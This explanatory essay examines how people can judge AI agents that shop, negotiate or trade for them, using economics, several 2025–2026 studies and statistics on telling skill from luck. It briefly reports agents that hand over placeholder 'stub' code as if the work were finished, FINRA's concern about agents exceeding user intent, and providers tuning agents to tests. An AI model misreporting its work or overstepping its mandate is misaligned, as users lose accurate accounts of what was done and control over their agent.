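# Whether users can judge the AI agents that act for them when there is no benchmark

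## What it takes to judge someone who acts for you

When someone delegates a decision or a task, economists call that person the principal and whoever acts on their behalf the agent. A house seller who hires an estate agent is a principal, and so is a saver who gives her money to a fund manager. People mostly delegate to someone who knows more about the work or has more time for it, which also makes it hard for them to tell afterwards whether the agent did it well.

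The agent can now be software. An AI agent acts for its user, for example by buying, negotiating or trading, without the user's approval of every step. The user is the principal, and the company that offers the agent is the provider. Software makes an old problem worse. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call the shopper's agent a "proxy consumer" and point out that nobody can spell out in advance what they would want in every situation, just as no contract can cover every event. The agent has to fill the gaps, and even an honest and capable one can serve its user badly by filling them in ways the user would not have chosen.

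### What consumer agents do in late 2026

Shopping is the main use of Muse, the best-known consumer agent, which Meta released in September 2026. Muse had more than 10 million users in the US and Canada within a month and a half, according to company figures in Marketing Brew's *Meta's Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. Over a quarter of its users shopped with it, and the average purchase was above $200. OpenAI sells a rival line of always-on agents called dots. Since 13 November, dots have been able to pay through a service called ChatGPT Wallet, but only after the user approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*. Muse also asks before it buys. For now, these agents search and choose on their own, but the user can veto each purchase.

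Most people seem to want to review a purchase before an agent completes it. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by the identity company Okta in which 31 percent of consumers were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without review and 67 percent were unlikely to. Use is still low in the US, where 8 percent of shoppers use agents for purchases. In China, 39 percent have made a purchase with one. Both figures appear in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), but they come from two different companies' reports, so the comparison is rough.

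Agents also haggle. A customer of the car-buying service CarEdge enters the model and price range she wants, and an AI agent then negotiates with dealers while she follows the conversations on a dashboard. And a columnist found that Muse, unprompted, offered to phone his internet provider and ask for the retention team, a small episode in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*

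Users can give up the most control in trading. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the end of September the American broker began offering agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. The agents follow plain-English instructions, which can range from buying shares once to running a strategy overnight, and users can choose whether to confirm each trade. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version.

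### Result, conduct and cost

A user can judge an agent by what it achieved, how it did the work and what it cost her, and these judgments often differ. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* recounts a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a technology startup and told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Judged by the result alone, the agent did what he wanted, but the opportunity came with a $30,000 fee that he could not afford.

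An agent's conduct includes how widely it searched as well as whether it followed its instructions. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports that the advertising agency Dentsu gave Muse and one of OpenAI's dots the same shopping tasks around Black Friday. Muse considered only one brand in eight of the ten cases where Dentsu had not named any, and the dot considered fewer than two on average. Reuters saw something similar when it had Muse buy presents for five fictional relatives. Muse set itself a limit of $60 for athletic shoes and then suggested only Skechers, though Nike and Adidas both sell plenty of shoes below that price. Any of these purchases may have been a good one, but a user who sees only the product that arrives can't tell how few alternatives the agent considered.

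FINRA, which regulates American brokers, is also concerned about conduct. In its 2026 supervisory report, summarised in The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, it warns of agents that act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or make decisions that are hard to follow. Conduct is worth judging separately from results because results depend partly on luck. An agent that puts all of a user's savings into one share is reckless even if the share doubles.

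Cost is simplest when there is a flat fee. Robinhood's customers instead pay by the token, the small unit of text in which AI companies meter use, although the cheapest model is free until the end of the year. Roberts notes that research-heavy strategies could increase the bill. The seller may also pay the provider. Meta plans to collect a commission from businesses on sales that Muse arranges, according to ASCII.jp's *メタが赤字覚悟で「Muse」を広める理由*, a Japanese article on why Meta is promoting the agent at a loss. Such a commission may not appear on the user's bill, but it gives the provider a financial interest in what she buys and from whom. An agent can also take up the user's time. Dentsu's staff had to clear four purchases by hand after the bank flagged them as possible fraud.

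### One insurance renewal, three verdicts

Suppose an agent renews a user's home insurance for £620 and charges her a £30 fee. She paid £600 for insurance last year. The best quote this year for comparable cover was £560. Without the agent, she would have let her old policy renew automatically at £690.

| Comparison | Price (pounds) | The agent's 620 looks | After the fee of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
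| Last year's price | 600 | 20 worse | 50 worse |
| Best comparable quote | 560 | 60 worse | 90 worse |
| Old policy left to renew | 690 | 70 better | 40 better |

The arithmetic is right in every row. Last year's price is probably the one she remembers, but it is the weakest comparison because nobody was offering her 600 this year. The 20-pound difference reflects both the agent's work and any change in insurance prices since then. The quote of 560 is a fair measure of the agent's skill because it was available and a better agent would have found it. But a user who would never have looked for that quote did not lose 60 pounds by delegating.

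Whether she gained by delegating depends on the price of her unassisted choice, meaning what she would have done without the agent. That choice would have cost her 690 pounds. The agent got a price of 620 pounds and the fee was 30, so she gained 690 − 620 − 30 = 40 pounds.

The unassisted choice is a counterfactual, an outcome that would have followed from a course not taken, so one can estimate it but never observe it. In this example, half of the estimate is easy because the insurer prints 690 on the renewal notice. The other half is a guess about what she would have done. Seeing 690 might have prompted her to spend an evening comparing prices. Researchers need careful methods to find out what people do when left alone.

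For investments the usual comparison is a reference portfolio, a simple and cheap portfolio that the investor could have held instead. Say a trading agent turns 10,000 pounds into 10,800 over a year in which a low-cost fund that tracks the whole share market would have produced 11,200. The user is 800 pounds up and still 400 short of what she could have had for almost no effort. If she would otherwise have left the money in an account that pays no interest, though, the agent made her 800 pounds better off before fees. The reference portfolio and the unassisted choice come apart here just as 560 and 690 do in the insurance case. (A fair comparison must also allow for risk, which this one ignores.)

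Providers often choose the baseline for their own savings claims. CarEdge charges $50 a month, and its co-founder Zach Shefska claims savings of a little over $1,500 per transaction in KGTV's *AI car-buying service CarEdge helps shoppers save money, skip dealership pressure*. The figure is given without a baseline, which could be the sticker price, the dealer's first offer or what the same customer would have paid alone. In a press release for a competing agent, CarDeal GPT, Coalescent Labs (2026) claims prices 12 to 29 percent below the manufacturer's list price and says that buyers who negotiate for themselves typically get 2 to 6 percent off. On a car with a list price of $40,000, 12 percent is $4,800, but a buyer who could have negotiated 6 percent off herself would save only $2,400 more by using the agent. These are a company's claims about its own early customers, but they include the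 baseline a reader needs to estimate how much the agent adds.

Muse can supply both a result and the standard a user judges it by. In Tom's Guide's *I tried turning Meta's Muse AI into my personal shopper*, a reviewer asked Muse for good bargain-hunting instructions. One of its suggestions was to have Muse state a product's typical price and then find listings below it. If Muse overstates the typical price, listings at the ordinary price will look like bargains.

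### Deciding better, or deciding with less effort

The insurance example assumes that the user cares only about money. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, give two reasons why people will delegate. One is to improve decisions they would otherwise make badly because they lack information or the problem is too hard for them. The other is to get decisions of similar or even somewhat lower quality with far less effort. According to the chapter, nobody enjoys watching an agent compile price lists for gas grills; people want the outcome, and they weigh its quality against the effort of getting it.

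"Good performance" therefore has two meanings. A second user would have spent three hours on comparison sites and found the quote of 560 pounds. The same agent gets her the same policy at 620. With the fee she pays 650, which is 90 pounds more than she would have paid alone, but she saves three hours. If she values an hour of her time at more than 30 pounds, the agent served her well. The first user gained 40 pounds in cash from an identical transaction, so a single figure for the agent's average result would not be enough for both users to judge how well it served them.

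Shahidi and colleagues also expect people to delegate tasks they would never have attempted themselves because the effort was not worth it. The call to the internet provider may be one of these. If so, the user would otherwise have done nothing, and any reduction in the bill beyond the agent's cost is a gain.

When a user delegates to save effort, checking the result can mean doing the work herself. To discover that 560 was available, she has to collect quotes, which is the job she wanted to avoid. The more effort an agent saves her, the less she will know about how well it did, unless someone else checks.

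### What a buyer can check, and when

Economists sort goods and services by when a buyer can judge their quality. She can judge a search good, such as a printer cartridge, before she pays, because she can read the model number and price. With an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, she finds out by using it. A credence good is a service she can't judge even after receiving it. The standard example is car repair. The mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, but the driver still doesn't know whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

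Delegated AI tasks fall into all of these classes. An order for a named product at the lowest price is close to a search good. Amazon and several other retailers block outside agents, so an agent may miss the lowest price, but the user can check Amazon's site herself. The choice of a gift, a hotel or a pair of running shoes is an experience good. The user soon learns whether the shoes fit, but what she notices about the agent along the way can mislead her.

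Negotiation and trading are mostly credence goods. The car buyer sees the final price but never the lowest price the dealer would have accepted. The investor sees her exact return but can't tell from it whether the agent decided well or was lucky. Home insurance falls into more than one class. The homeowner can check the price before she signs. She finds out how the insurer handles claims when a pipe bursts, and if none ever does, she may never learn whether the agent chose the right cover.

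Repetition helps in some of these cases. Someone who delegates the grocery order every week builds up a record of how well the agent does, but someone who buys a home once a decade does not. Users therefore can't always rely on experience to tell good agents from bad. Shahidi and colleagues predict that people will adopt agents first where the stakes are high, where options take much effort to evaluate and where the other side knows more. Their examples include property, investment, used cars and insurance. In most of these markets, people already hire human experts because they can't judge the matter themselves.

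### Two senses of "benchmark"

So far every comparison has been between two results, as with the 620 and the 560 or the portfolio and the index fund. In finance, a benchmark is the result against which one compares an agent's result. AI researchers mostly use the word for a fixed set of tasks on which they score models. Hadfield and Koh use it both ways within a few pages, for tests of how agents behave and for an idealised market that serves as a standard of comparison. It is clearer to keep "benchmark" for the result one compares against and to call the fixed set of tasks a capability test.

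A user can have a benchmark for a model's general ability without having one for a particular result, and vice versa. She can learn from a high score on a capability test that a model can handle tasks of a certain kind, but not whether 620 pounds was a good price. Dentsu's trial provided a little of both. The agency set identical tasks, had another AI model, Claude, write the brief and act as judge, and gave the dot a B+ and Muse a B−, so each agent's result served as the other's benchmark. It also worked out that Muse, which had waited until Black Friday, spent $14.32 more than it would have by buying in the middle of the week. Posted prices make that difference fairly easy to estimate, but there is no such record of a dealer's unstated minimum.

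Shahidi and colleagues predict substantial demand for reliable information about how agents perform, and they expect capability tests to meet part of this demand, alongside word of mouth. They wrote in 2025, when by their own account the product did not yet exist in the form they imagined, and they offer no data on what buyers of agents consult. They say buyers will want an agent that is capable, knows their preferences and acts on those preferences to their benefit. A capability test mainly measures capability. It cannot show whether the agent understood a particular user or favoured a shop that pays its provider.

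They also think consumers are right to worry about providers gaming tests. A provider can tune an agent to the tasks in a well-known test, which raises its score without lowering what the user pays for insurance.

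## What people notice about their own AI agents

A user who doesn't trust test scores can still judge an agent from her own experience. She sees what it bought, what it spent and whether it did as she asked. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is often enough to catch an agent that fails outright. It helps far less when the agent completes the task but does it worse than another agent would have.

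### Errors in plain sight

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), Ma, Yang and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between the end of January and late April 2026. They kept the 73,093 in which people described their own use. GPT-5 mini, a language model, labelled each one with what the writer cared about (dependability or affordability, for example), whether the writer got it, and which part of the agent was concerned. In 54.6 percent of these posts and comments, the writer got what they cared about.

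These users do find fault with their agents. One complained that an agent kept planning and never acted, however often the user approved the plan. Another had been paying for 48 automatic checks a day in which the agent only looked for scheduled tasks. Among posts about how well a task went, 67.7 percent of writers got what they cared about. The figure was 76.1 percent for posts about time saved, although people can misjudge that, as software developers using AI tools have done. It was only 34.7 percent for posts about money and other metered resources, and 29.4 percent for posts about the effort of supervising the agent.

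Some failures took longer to find. One user warned that free models "don't always fail loudly" and may hand over a stub, placeholder code that looks finished, and then move on. People who had been misled this way went back to checking the work themselves. The posts include only failures that someone discovered, so they can't show how many went unnoticed. Fewer than 2 percent of the 44,767 posts that described a consequence were mainly about how much the writer could rely on the agent.

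The posts are a better guide to what people complain about than to how often agents fail. People who install OpenClaw and discuss it on Reddit are probably more technical than the average shopper, and someone who posted ten times is counted ten times. Six human coders checked the model's labels on 400 posts and mostly agreed with them. But the coders could see the labels while deciding, and Ma and colleagues had used the same posts to develop the coding rules.

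People who have never used an agent also expect to react strongly to mistakes. In one survey, 60 percent of respondents said they would stop using a shopping agent after a single mistake. In another, 66 percent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and 11 percent trusted it to place an order. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of four UK regulators, cites both surveys in its Consumer Interest and AI report. The figures here come from a law firm's summary of that report, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

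The 66 and the 11 make more sense as a view of what could go badly wrong than of what a user can check. A user can see an unwanted order on the card statement, but a price comparison that left out the cheapest shop looks like any other.

It is also doubtful that 60 percent would actually quit. The OpenClaw users rarely quit after repeated failures. They switched models or hosts, or gave the agent easier work, though people who did quit may have stopped posting. Users also can't quit over mistakes they don't notice, such as an agent overpaying by 5 percent every week.

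### A worse deal that looks normal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether people notice a worse deal. In December 2025 the company, the maker of Claude, ran a week-long classifieds market for 69 volunteers from its San Francisco staff. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent got $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

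One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He didn't need a benchmark to spot that.

The less visible differences come from a part of the experiment that Anthropic kept secret. It ran four copies of the market with the same people and belongings, and only one copy counted. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Someone with desirable things to sell will do well with almost any agent, but the random assignment let Anthropic compare the same person or item across markets and separate the agent's contribution from the appeal of the goods.

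| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. By that standard, Opus got its users more deals and better prices, but the evidence that it sold a larger share of their items is just short of the threshold.

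The median price was only $12, so a gap of $2.50 is proportionally large. People took part in five or six deals per market on average, so the weaker agent cost a person roughly $12 to $15, plus the two missed deals. The gap was much larger for some items. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while in another copy of the market Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

The participants' ratings show almost none of this. They scored the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) through 4 (fair to both) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku one.

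They had more information than an ordinary user, because they saw the results of all four markets before they answered, though not which model had acted for them. One possible explanation is that people judge a deal without comparing it with others. Thirty-eight dollars is not an unfair price for a broken bike, and without the other market nobody would have thought of $65. The sellers may also have compared the deal with keeping the bike, in which case they were right to be content. Forty-six percent of the participants said they would pay for such a service.

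The experiment gives stronger evidence for the price gap than for the claim that people didn't notice it. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus bundle for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 60% of people in general preferred it, a sample this size would fail to detect that preference more than 80% of the time. The ranking also depends on which items a person got, and someone could reasonably prefer a bundle with slightly worse prices and a better snowboard. In the fairness averages, complaints from the two sides of a deal can cancel out. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey.

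The setting also limits the result, because the participants were volunteers at one AI company who traded small items with colleagues using money from their employer. A person selling a car would have more reason to check the going price. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic also sells both models and has a commercial interest in showing that the stronger one gets better deals. It published its data and full regression results, so others can check the calculations.

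Users can also credit a good result to the wrong cause. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and the items these agents sold went for about $6 more. Almost all of that gain came from the sellers' asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. The remaining difference was around a dollar, which could easily be chance. A seller who saw only the higher sale prices would naturally conclude that hard bargaining had raised them. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less either.

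### Wrong beliefs rather than carelessness

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) offers evidence against the idea that people miss these differences because little depends on them and they don't try very hard. In its experiment, subjects had to choose between two agents for themselves.

The subjects were 267 American adults recruited online between February and April 2026. Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions describing how they liked to choose. Claude Opus 4.5 served as two separate agents for each participant, one given the 13 choices and the other given the written instructions. Before seeing either agent at work, the participant had to say which one should act for them. The participant then chose from 13 new pairs of lotteries, and both agents chose from the same pairs without seeing the participant's answers.

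An agent's match rate is the share of the new pairs in which it picked the same lottery as the subject. If it agreed with her on 10 of the 13, its match rate was 77 percent. The experimenters knew what each subject chose unassisted, so for each subject "the better agent" meant the one that matched those choices more often. An agent that departed from her choices to make wiser ones would have scored lower.

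The agent with the past choices had an average match rate of 74 percent, compared with 71 percent for the agent with the written instructions and 65 percent for an agent that knew nothing about the subject. Past choices worked better for 46 percent of subjects and instructions for 28 percent, while the remaining 27 percent got the same match rate from both (figures are rounded). Among subjects for whom one agent did better, 56 percent had chosen that agent. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, and the difference is small enough to be chance (p = 0.133).

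Later in the session the subjects guessed how many of the 13 choices each agent had got right, and earned 25 cents for each correct guess. Most of them (82 percent) had picked the agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so poor decisions came mostly from wrong estimates rather than carelessness. Those who chose the agent with written instructions believed on average that it was ahead, when it was behind. Those who chose the agent with past choices were right about which was ahead but greatly overestimated the lead.

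This is fairly good evidence that the failure lies in people's beliefs, but they guessed after making the decision, so some may have adjusted their guesses to fit what they had already done. The 25 cents was a weak incentive to be honest with themselves.

The result is also easy to overstate. Excluding ties leaves about 195 people, so the true share of good choices could be as high as about 63 percent. The experiment shows that people are poor at predicting which agent will understand them. It did not test how well they learn from an agent's record, because nobody had seen the agents' results.

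The written instructions did worse because the subjects mostly hadn't put the useful information into words, though it was possible to do so. Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each subject's preferences from her 13 choices, under the same directions that the subjects had received. An agent with one of these descriptions matched 73 percent, about the same as the agent that saw the choices themselves. The subjects' instructions averaged 239 characters, and Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546.

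A user can check whether an agent followed her instructions and will notice if it ignored them. She is much less likely to notice that her instructions left out something she cares about, because the agent did exactly what she asked. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight and gets a nine-hour layover will discover the omission when she travels, but someone whose agent chooses lotteries or investments may never discover it.

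The main findings held when the researchers replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They also gave each model both kinds of information at once and looked at the cases where the two kinds pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the written instructions in 67 percent of its cases and GPT in 49 percent of its own. Two agents with the same information about a user can therefore act differently for a reason she cannot see.

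### Showing people where two agents differ

Users may judge agents better if someone shows them the right comparison. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 online participants and a simple computer game. A software agent moved around a grid, earning points for some coloured balls and losing points for others and for stepping in lava. Participants watched it play and corrected its moves. The system then proposed replacing it with whichever ready-made version agreed best with the corrections. Participants knew that the new version could be worse. In each of five rounds, most of them had to decide whether to accept it.

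Before deciding, one group watched the old and new versions side by side on the board where they had made their corrections. A second group watched them on a random board, and a third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and got every update automatically. The researchers then checked whether each participant had ended up with the version that scored better across a fixed set of 18 boards.

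When the new version was worse, people who saw the board where the two versions differed most made the right choice 72.7 percent of the time. Those who saw the familiar board were right only 42.0 percent of the time, so they accepted more than half of the harmful updates after watching both versions play.

What people watched was accurate, but a new version could play better on the corrected board and worse elsewhere. In the control group, updates improved play on that board in 74 percent of cases but improved the average across all boards in only 65 percent. People who saw the corrected board were good at judging play on it. When an update had helped there, they chose correctly 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for the group that saw the largest difference. Their mistake was to assume that the rest of the agent's play had improved too. A user who tries an agent on her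 weekly groceries and then trusts it with her insurance makes a similar assumption.

Participants also couldn't tell which demonstrations had served them well. There was no real difference in how satisfied they were with the explanations, which the familiar-board group rated 4.98 on average and the largest-difference group 4.90, on a scale from 1 to 7. The familiar-board group gave higher ratings, 5.06 against 4.55, when asked whether the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. A provider that relied on satisfaction surveys would have had no reason to choose the largest-difference demonstrations, which helped participants catch more harmful updates.

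It is unclear how far this applies to agents that shop or negotiate. Participants knew the game's scoring rule: four points for a blue ball, two for a green one, minus two for a red one, minus three for lava and a small penalty for every step. Solomon and colleagues used the same rule to find the board on which the two versions differed most. Finding such a board requires a way to measure which agent is better, and there usually isn't one for choosing a gift or a phone contract.

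A provider could still offer a cruder version by running two agents on the same request and showing the user both results, as in Dentsu's Black Friday trial. She could then see that one agent had found a cheaper hotel or looked at more brands. But someone has to choose which requests to show her, and a provider could pick the ones where its own agent looks best.

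## How many results it takes to tell skill from luck

Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, taught a trading agent to think about risk the way he does and started it with simulated money. After some tuning, it returned about 7 percent in 30 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies and a sensible comparison, gained roughly 4.5 percent over the same days. But an agent that makes speculative trades could easily end a month 6 points above or below the index by chance. If gaps of that size were typical of Nesler's agent, it would beat the index by roughly 2.5 points or more about one month in three even if it had no skill.

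### Excess results and their spread

Nesler's 2.5 points are an excess result, the agent's result minus the benchmark's. A single excess result mixes skill with luck. Over many results, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the average moves closer to the excess due to skill. How many results it takes to tell skill from luck depends on their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. When results follow a bell curve, about two-thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average.

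Investors divide the average excess result by the spread and call the answer the information ratio, or IR. The average of T independent results has a spread √T times smaller than that of a single result, so the same average means more when it comes from a longer record. The t-statistic combines the two:

t = IR × √T

If an agent had no skill, t would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5 percent of the time, so a t of 2 roughly matches the usual p-value threshold of 0.05.

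Suppose an investing agent's true average return is 2 percentage points a year above its benchmark, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 6 points. Its information ratio is 2 ÷ 6, or one third. The expected t-statistic is that ratio times the square root of the number of years, so the user needs 36 years of results for it to reach 2.

| Years of results | Expected t | Chance that the agent trails its benchmark | Chance that t reaches 2 |
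|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 37% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 15% | 17% |
| 36 | 2.0 | 2% | 50% |
| 71 | 2.8 | under 1% | 79% |

An agent that beats its benchmark by 2 percent a year is a good one, since it doubles an investor's money relative to the benchmark in about 35 years. Yet after five years, almost a quarter of its users would be behind the benchmark and might reasonably think of firing it. Checking the account more often doesn't reduce the 36 years needed to reach a t of 2. The average monthly excess return is a twelfth of the yearly one, and its standard deviation is 6 ÷ √12, or about 1.7 points, so 432 monthly results give the same t as 36 yearly ones.

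Users can judge a shopping agent sooner because purchases can come every week. If an agent saves 3 pounds per purchase with a spread of 15 pounds, its information ratio is 0.2 and the user needs 100 purchases, or almost two years of weekly shopping. She would need fewer if she reduced the spread, much of which probably comes from differences unrelated to the agent, such as one kettle being on sale and another at full price. If comparing prices for the same product on the same day cut the spread to 5 pounds, 11 purchases would be enough. Anthropic's Project Deal gained precision in the same way, by having different models sell the same bike.

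A user doesn't always need a t of 2, though. If two agents cost the same and switching is easy, she may as well use the one with the better record, because it is somewhat more likely to be the better agent. She should want stronger evidence before she pays a large fee or hands over her savings.

### Counting successes and failures

For many tasks there is no price to compare. The agent books the right train or it doesn't, and the user can only count. Say one agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 85 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (researchers call this chance the power of a test) at the usual 5 percent significance level, she needs this many tasks from each agent:

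n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle bracket measures the noise in the two success rates. Because the gap between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. If each agent did only 20 tasks, the worse one would do at least as well as the better one about 40 percent of the time.

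A record with no failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. An agent that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 tasks without a failure. So after 100 clean tasks, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 percent, which may be fine for restaurant bookings but not for bank transfers. The highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the number of clean tasks, so it would take about 3,000 of them to bring that rate down to one in a thousand.

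### When a user's own experience is enough

Large differences take far fewer tasks to detect. By the same formula, telling a 95 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 32 tasks per agent, which someone who delegates a task every day would reach in about a month. This is probably why the OpenClaw users on Reddit were good at spotting agents that didn't work.

Users learn most from experience when tasks are frequent, similar, low-stakes and quick to show a result. Results vary less when tasks are similar, and low stakes let the user learn from failures without much harm. Reordering household goods and scheduling meetings fit this description well. Managing a pension meets almost none of these conditions, since the investor retires once and finds out decades later whether she has enough money.

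The simplest problem is that some tasks are rare. If an agent saves a car buyer 1,000 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars, she would have to buy 16 cars to expect a t-statistic of 2. Few people buy that many in a lifetime, let alone through the same agent.

Rare large losses are worse because the record looks good until one happens. An agent might normally save 3 pounds per purchase, but once in every 200 purchases make a mistake that costs 800 pounds. On average, its user would lose about a pound per purchase. Yet 61 percent of users would make 100 purchases without seeing the mistake. Their steady savings and small spread would give them an excellent t-statistic, which would be misleading because the formula only uses the spread seen so far.

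### The record of an agent that no longer exists

Even when a user has enough results to judge an agent, those results can stop being useful if the provider changes the model, which can happen within weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the contestants in a trading contest that ended in early November 2025. ForkLog reported that the next round, which finished a month later, included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

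If a provider replaces the model every six months, a weekly shopper makes 26 purchases with each version. The expected t would be only 1 for the shopping agent above and 0.24 for the investing agent. She could combine the old results with the new ones, but she would be measuring an average of two agents, one of which she can no longer use.

The old version's record is still some evidence about the new one, which may use the same tools and instructions. If the new version is more capable overall, it may well be better at her task too, but it could also take more risk or lose a habit that happened to suit her. Even if the model stays the same, its behaviour can change when the provider rewrites its instructions. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a post by the startup that organised the trading contest, reports that models were highly sensitive to seemingly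 trivial prompt changes.

Users may not even know which version produced a result. Brokers now offer plug-ins that connect Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT to a customer's trading account. In Adoni (2026), *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, the lawyer Christiana Aristidou expects that disputes over such trades will depend partly on whether anyone can prove which version acted. Users need the same information to interpret an agent's performance record. If a provider dated each version and ran the old and new ones on the same tasks for a while, users could estimate how much of the old record applies to the new version.

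### Pooling records across users

Combining many people's results is the obvious way to get a larger sample. 100 users make as many purchases in a week as one user makes in almost two years. With thousands of users, a provider could measure a saving of 3 pounds precisely and would also discover the 800-pound mistakes.

A record pooled across users helps a particular user only if her tasks resemble theirs and the same version of the agent handled them. The record also has to include every user, including those who lost money and closed their accounts, because leaving them out makes the agent look more skilled than it is. And an average over all users can hide differences between them, for example if the agent does well on electronics and she mostly buys clothes.

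The formula also assumes that one user's luck is independent of another's. That is roughly true when one person buys a kettle and another a tent, but much less true of trading, because agents running on the same model are likely to buy similar shares at similar times. Nine of ten major brokers and platforms with plug-ins allow Claude, according to Adoni. A deputy governor of the Bank of England has warned that agents could follow one another.

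When any two accounts' excess results have a correlation of ρ, n accounts carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 10,000 accounts provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. Pooling them would then reduce the time needed to tell the investing agent's skill from luck from 36 years to 3.6. Someone who treated the accounts as independent would wrongly believe that a day or two was enough.

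### Luck among mutual funds

Long records don't solve the problem either when there are many agents to choose from, because some of them will have been lucky for a long time. If 10 of 100 investing agents have the skill in the example above and the other 90 have none, about one skilled agent and two unskilled ones will have a t above 2 after five years. A user who picks from these three will probably pick one of the unskilled ones.

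In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) looked for skill among 3,156 actively managed American share funds between January 1984 and September 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, which is how much more it returned than a passive mix of investments with the same exposure to the market, small companies and cheap ("value") shares. To see what luck alone could produce, they subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns. This left realistic returns for an imaginary world in which every manager had just enough skill to cover the fund's costs.

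They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, some more than once, and recalculated every fund's t-statistic. They did this 10,000 times. Each draw used the same months for all funds, so the simulated funds kept the real funds' tendency to rise and fall together. If many real managers had more than enough skill to cover their costs, the best real funds should have had higher t-statistics than the best simulated ones.

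About 30 percent of the real funds had a positive alpha after costs, but Fama and French conclude that most of these were lucky. Funds around the 90th percentile, whose managers most investors would call skilled, had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percent a year for as long as they were in the sample, which for the average fund was a little over nine years. But in about 90 percent of the simulations, the fund at the same rank had a higher t-statistic. Only the top 3 percent of real funds did about as well as their simulated counterparts. Some of their managers probably were skilled, therefore, but Fama and French could not tell them from the lucky ones.

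In returns before expenses, they did find both good and bad managers. They estimate that true alpha varies between funds with a standard deviation of 1.25 percent a year, while the typical error in measuring one fund's alpha was 3.4 percent. With that much noise, a fund with a true alpha of 1.25 percent would need, very roughly, more than 200 years of returns to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

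*Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) shows that Fama and French's test was too strict. A fund with a short history can receive even fewer months in a simulation than it really had, and such small samples produce extreme t-statistics by chance. The simulations therefore overstate the effect of luck, and the test misses some skilled funds. Fama and French had noticed the uneven sampling but thought it slightly favoured finding skill. Kosowski and colleagues had earlier found that a substantial share of funds outperform, but Harvey and Liu show that the method behind that finding errs in the opposite direction. Harvey and Liu's corrected evidence lies between the results of the two earlier studies.

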